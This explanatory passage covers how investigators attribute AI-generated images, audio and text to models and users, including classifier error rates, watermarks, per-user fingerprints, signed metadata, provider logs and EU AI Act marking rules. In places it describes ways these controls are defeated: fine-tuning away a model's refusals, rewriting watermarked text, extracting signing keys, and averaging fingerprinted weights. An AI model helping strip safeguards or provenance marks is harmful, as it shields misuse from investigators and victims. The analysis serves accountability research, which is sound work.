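Some evidence can point to a person or computer without first identifying the model. The original voice in a converted recording can lead investigators to a person even if the conversion program is unknown. A recovered prompt can tie a picture to a particular computer if investigators find the same prompt stored there.

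Each step from model to operator to person adds uncertainty. If an investigator is 90% sure of the model, 80% sure of the operator given that model, and 70% sure of the person given that operator, the whole accusation is about 50% likely to be right (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

Fine-tuning also makes attribution harder. The developer of an open model may have trained it to refuse sexual or violent requests, and someone else may have trained the refusals away and shared the result. Because the altered copy's output keeps most of the model family's traces, an analyst could easily mistake a fine-tuned SDXL for the original. Attributing the image to SDXL would then point to a developer whose own version might have refused the request.

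### When the true model is not on the list

The accuracy that a paper reports usually covers only the models its classifier knows. Take a classifier that is right for 98.9% of pictures from the models on its list, as Livne and colleagues found for RPA, their patch-based image classifier, with 25 models. Suppose that 30% of the pictures in an investigator's files come from models that are not on the list, and that 15% of those slip past the classifier's "none of these" test. These two numbers are invented for illustration. Of 1,000 pictures:

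- 700 come from listed models. If the classifier rejects none of them, it names the right source for about 692 and the wrong one for about 8.
- 300 come from unlisted models. The classifier rejects 255 and gives the other 45 to a listed model, always wrongly.

The classifier has named a source for 745 pictures, and about 53 of those names are wrong. That is 7.1%, more than six times the 1.1% that the reported accuracy suggests. In general, with u as the share of pictures from unlisted models, a as the accuracy on listed ones and s as the share of unlisted pictures that slip through:

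share of wrong names = ((1 − u) × (1 − a) + u × s) / ((1 − u) + u × s)

RPA did much worse than this in its open-set test, accepting 95% of pictures from known models and about 48% of those from unseen ones. The last column of the table uses these rates but leaves out cases where RPA accepts a picture from a listed model and names the wrong model, so the true error would be somewhat higher.

| Pictures from unlisted models (%) | Wrong names if 15% slip through (%) | Wrong names at RPA's measured rates (%) |
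|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | at least 5 |
| 30 | 7 | at least 18 |
| 50 | 14 | at least 34 |
| 70 | 27 | at least 54 |

Nobody knows which row applies to a given investigation, but a classifier covers only a few dozen of the models in circulation, so the share of content from models it doesn't cover could be large.

The average error rate also doesn't show which developers are wrongly accused most often. Suppose the 700 listed pictures come from 25 models, 28 from each, and all 45 pictures wrongly attributed to a listed model come from fine-tuned copies of one of those models. The classifier would name that model for about 73 pictures, only 28 of which it made. Accusations against its developer would be wrong about 62% of the time, while the error rate over all models stayed at 7%.

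### How investigators come to name a model

Much of what the public knows about misuse comes from the companies whose models were misused. Bengio and colleagues report, based on security analyses by AI companies, that malicious actors and groups associated with states use AI tools to help with cyber operations. A company that examines its own service can start from a suspicious account and follow it to the output. It already knows which model produced the output, so it doesn't need a fingerprint, and it can see the requests too.

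Such reports can identify the model reliably and still give a lopsided picture of misuse overall. No provider has account records for a model that someone runs on their own computer, so misuse of open-weight models is less likely to be discovered this way. Prior odds estimated from published cases have the same bias, making hosted models look more common among offenders than they are.

Outsiders who examine an incident tend to reach less specific attributions. In the 2024 fraud against Arup, researchers named only a technique, live voice conversion, which many programs offer. In the dispute over the media player's pull request, nobody named a tool. Sometimes, though, careless users reveal which chatbot they used by pasting in a line that names it.

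### Marks, records and logs compared

Providers can supply evidence that traces cannot. Each kind depends on someone's cooperation and fails in its own way.

| Evidence | Who has to cooperate | What a match supports | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive traces | Nobody, though some tests need the model's weights | The file resembles one model's output | Unlisted models, new versions, compression, forgery |
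| Watermark | The provider, who embeds it and holds the key | The provider's model probably wrote or reworked the content | Rewriting, short texts, copied marks, models without one |
| Per-user mark | The distributor, who gives every user a different copy | The picture came from one user's copy | Stolen copies, users who combine their copies |
| Signed metadata | The provider, and every program that later handles the file | The holder of a signing key made the record | Screenshots, uploads, leaked keys |
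| Provider logs | The provider, sometimes under legal compulsion | One account received this output | Deleted logs, shared accounts, privately run models |

When a model could equally well continue a sentence with "overcast" or "grey", the choice normally depends on a random number. The watermark described in Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text still varies as usual, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match those the key would produce.

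Suppose, as a simplification, that a text contains 20 such choices, each between two equally likely words. Watermarked text agrees with the key every time, and other text agrees by chance half the time, so full agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2²⁰, about a million. If someone then replaces six of the 20 words at random, about 17 choices should still agree. Ordinary text would have at least 17 agreements in only about one case in 776. If Claude proofread a letter and chose only three of its words, the likelihood ratio is at most 2³, or 8.

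Anthropic acknowledges similar limits for the real watermark. It works poorly on short passages, and factual statements and code leave little room for it. A match doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it contains no information about the user, organisation or chat. Finding no watermark doesn't establish that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key.

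Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could mark their own writing as AI-made by having Claude clean up, translate or format it. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the risk is small for light corrections, because nearly all the words are still the person's. The warning is justified for translation, since Claude chooses every word. A watermark match on a translated press release would correctly indicate that Claude was involved, but would be misleading about who composed the statement.

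Signed metadata can carry more detail than a watermark. When Claude makes a picture file, it attaches a C2PA credential recording that Claude made or processed the file, with no identifying information about the user. A signature is reliable only if its key stays secret, and when software runs entirely on a user's machine, the user may be able to extract the key and sign whatever they like.

Logs are the only item in the table that routinely identifies an account. If a long text appears word for word in a provider's records, that is very strong evidence that the model produced it for the account recorded there. The account holder may still not be the person who requested the text if several people share the login or someone stole it.

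### A different mark for each user

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace an image to a particular customer without logs. The method adds a small module to the image decoder and sets the module's parameters from a string of bits that is different for each customer. Every image made with a customer's copy then carries that customer's bits, which a separate network reads with an accuracy above 99.5%. Making a copy for a new customer needs no further training. Fei, Dai and colleagues call these marks fingerprints, but they are closer to watermarks because the distributor embeds them deliberately.

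The share of matching bits decides whose copy made a picture:

match = (number of bits that agree with the user's string) / (total number of bits)

Fei and colleagues distinguish between checking a picture against one customer who is already suspected and searching all customers for the best match, rejecting the picture if no match is close enough. The search is more likely to produce a false match. Suppose the strings have 32 bits and a match needs at least 28. An unrelated picture whose bits come out at random would have about a 1 in 104,000 chance of matching a given customer. If the distributor has 100,000 customers, searching them all would produce about one false match on average, with a 62% chance of at least one. A match is therefore strong evidence against a customer whom investigators already suspected, but weak evidence if it is the only reason for suspecting them.

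Customers can also cooperate to defeat the marks. With earlier methods, two customers can average the weights of their copies to get a model that makes good pictures but carries neither customer's string. Its pictures may even match the string of someone who wasn't involved.

The defence makes the copies incompatible with each other. In a toy version, one copy multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies by −2 and then by −3. Both give 6 times the input, but averaging their numbers gives 0 and 0, so the combined model always outputs 0. The real method reorders, rescales and flips the signs of the module's numbers in a way that differs for each customer and leaves the pictures unchanged. In a test with Stable Diffusion 2, combining two protected copies raised the FID, a measure of how far pictures are from real ones, from 23 to 79.

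Per-user marks work better for licensed software than for freely published weights, because a developer who offers one public file gives everyone the same copy. The marks identify the copy, not the person who ran it, so a customer whose copy leaks would appear to have made whatever strangers generate with it.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated. The European Union gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, in an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

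The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how to comply by marking content with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no watermark either. According to Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026), the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after talks with major providers. IPTC (2026), the standards body for news media, notes that only C2PA currently meets the criteria for signed metadata.

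These rules serve detection much better than attribution. The signed record must indicate whether the content is AI-generated, but the Code only encourages providers to add the system's name, the company and the time, with the model's version number as a further option. In practice, a watermark points to a provider because each provider offers a detector for its own marks. The marking rules don't require a mark that can be traced to a user, and the Code explicitly creates no general commitment to log prompts.

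The Code's terms can also be confusing. It uses "fingerprinting" to mean storing a condensed description of each output in a database and checking files against it, much like logging. This is optional and does not satisfy the marking duty by itself. The Code calls detection from traces "forensic detection", which is also optional. The drafters said in June 2026 that such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the legal requirements. Providers that offer forensic detection may restrict the results to verified experts.

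Other provisions would help an investigator. Signatories must let the police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers use their detectors for free and without a limit on requests. On request, the detector must return a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A court could then check that the file in evidence is the one that was tested. A signatory that replaces a detector must make sure the new one still recognises older content. By contrast, a classifier that works from style or texture may need retraining after every model release.

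For now, an investigator with an anonymous picture may have to try each provider's detector in turn, which raises the chance of a false match. If 50 independent detectors each had a false-positive rate of 1%, at least one would flag an ordinary photograph about 39% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, this falls to about 5%. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common way of directing people to the right detector, such as a readable label in the file that identifies it.

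### Gaps in the marking rules

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, among the signatories of the part for providers. In September 2026 the list did not include xAI, Midjourney or Stability AI, whose generators appear in many attribution tests. The European Commission stresses that the legal duty applies with or without a signature. However, companies that have not signed must show in other ways that their marking is adequate.

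The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define which AI outputs must be marked. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the exceptions include source code, AI translations, short outputs such as captions, and standard editing that keeps the meaning. Claude's watermark goes further than the law requires, since it marks translations. The exception for code matters most for misuse, because an investigator with a malicious program may have no mark to look for and will depend on comments, naming habits and leftover text, all of which a careful author can delete.

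Open weights are another gap. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the guidelines keep open-source AI systems under Article 50 but treat components separately, including models that are not systems in themselves. The duty would then seem to fall on whoever turns published weights into a working service. Someone who does that at home to deceive people is unlikely to add a watermark and may well remove one the developer built in.

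Attribution can determine which authority is responsible. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. National authorities will usually supervise services that one company builds on another company's model. Someone who traces misuse to a model, but not to the company whose service used it, could therefore complain to the wrong authority.

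The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and copy a provider's data when it suspects a breach. It has these powers to supervise companies under the AI Act, not to identify the anonymous author of a threat. However, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended law prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, so evidence that a particular system made such an image may now count against its provider as well as its user.

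### What a court would need to see

Camera fingerprints provide a standard for judging AI traces. Researchers had tested camera fingerprinting on over a million images by the time it reached an American federal court, while RPA's main tests used about 10,000 images from each of two collections. Image generators also change faster than cameras.

An expert would also have to show that error rates from a test collection apply to the case at hand. This means showing that the classifier had been run on similar material, with similar compression and from models of similar age, and showing what it returns when the true source is not among its candidate models. The Code has a comparable provision for providers. Their tests must include content from outside their own systems, measure error rates at different lengths and on different subjects, and check whether someone could copy a mark onto other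 content.

The accused needs a way to contest the result. In proceedings before the AI Office, a company has a right of access to the file, but not to confidential information. The secret key used in SPRINT, the image test described earlier, might count as confidential, and without it the company could not repeat the test.

### Leads and accusations

Researchers who favour using traces point out that a lead only has to be reliable enough to justify the next check. Traces can also be used on files without a watermark, as Yao and Juarez recommend. These include most old files and most output from people who avoid services that add watermarks. Looking for a trace takes little effort and doesn't require the provider's permission.

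ATLAS attributes prose to model families. On newer model versions and unfamiliar kinds of text, its attributions had a likelihood ratio of about 12. If five families are equally likely at first, an attribution to Claude raises the probability that Claude wrote the text from 20% to 75%. An investigator could then ask Anthropic to search its records. Suppose the search would find the text 80% of the time if Claude had written it. A match would make it nearly certain which model wrote the text. A failed search would lower the probability for Claude to about 38%, greatly weakening the lead before anyone was accused.

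The Code's drafters took the opposite position for public use, and they had good reason to be cautious. Errors are concentrated on models with many relatives or imitators, as with the Chinese models whose prose ATLAS attributed to Claude. An adversary may also have planted the trace. Most people have no record to check the verdict against. A student has no log proving they wrote an essay without AI, and a provider without complete logs cannot prove that its model never made a picture.

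A flag can do harm even when it is treated only as a lead. A teacher who looks more closely at a student's work because of a flag may already see the student differently. Requesting logs exposes private conversations, possibly those of someone uninvolved in the case. When what a detector looks for is rare, most of its flags may fall on innocent work, as the detector for coding agents showed.

The disagreement narrows once it is clear how the finding will be used. Traces are strong enough to help investigators choose which provider to ask, which detector to run, or which of several seized computers to examine first. They are too weak to support a public accusation on their own, and weaker still against a person, because ordinary style or texture traces don't identify who used the model. The objections are much weaker when investigators can check the trace against a second, independent record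 before anyone is harmed by the finding.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because no provider has logs to search. Investigators who seize a suspect's computer may find a fine-tuned model on it. They can then compare how well that model and the public original reconstruct the picture in question. If the fine-tuned model does clearly better, the result links the picture to a model that few people may have had. It is still worth checking whether the suspect shared that model online.
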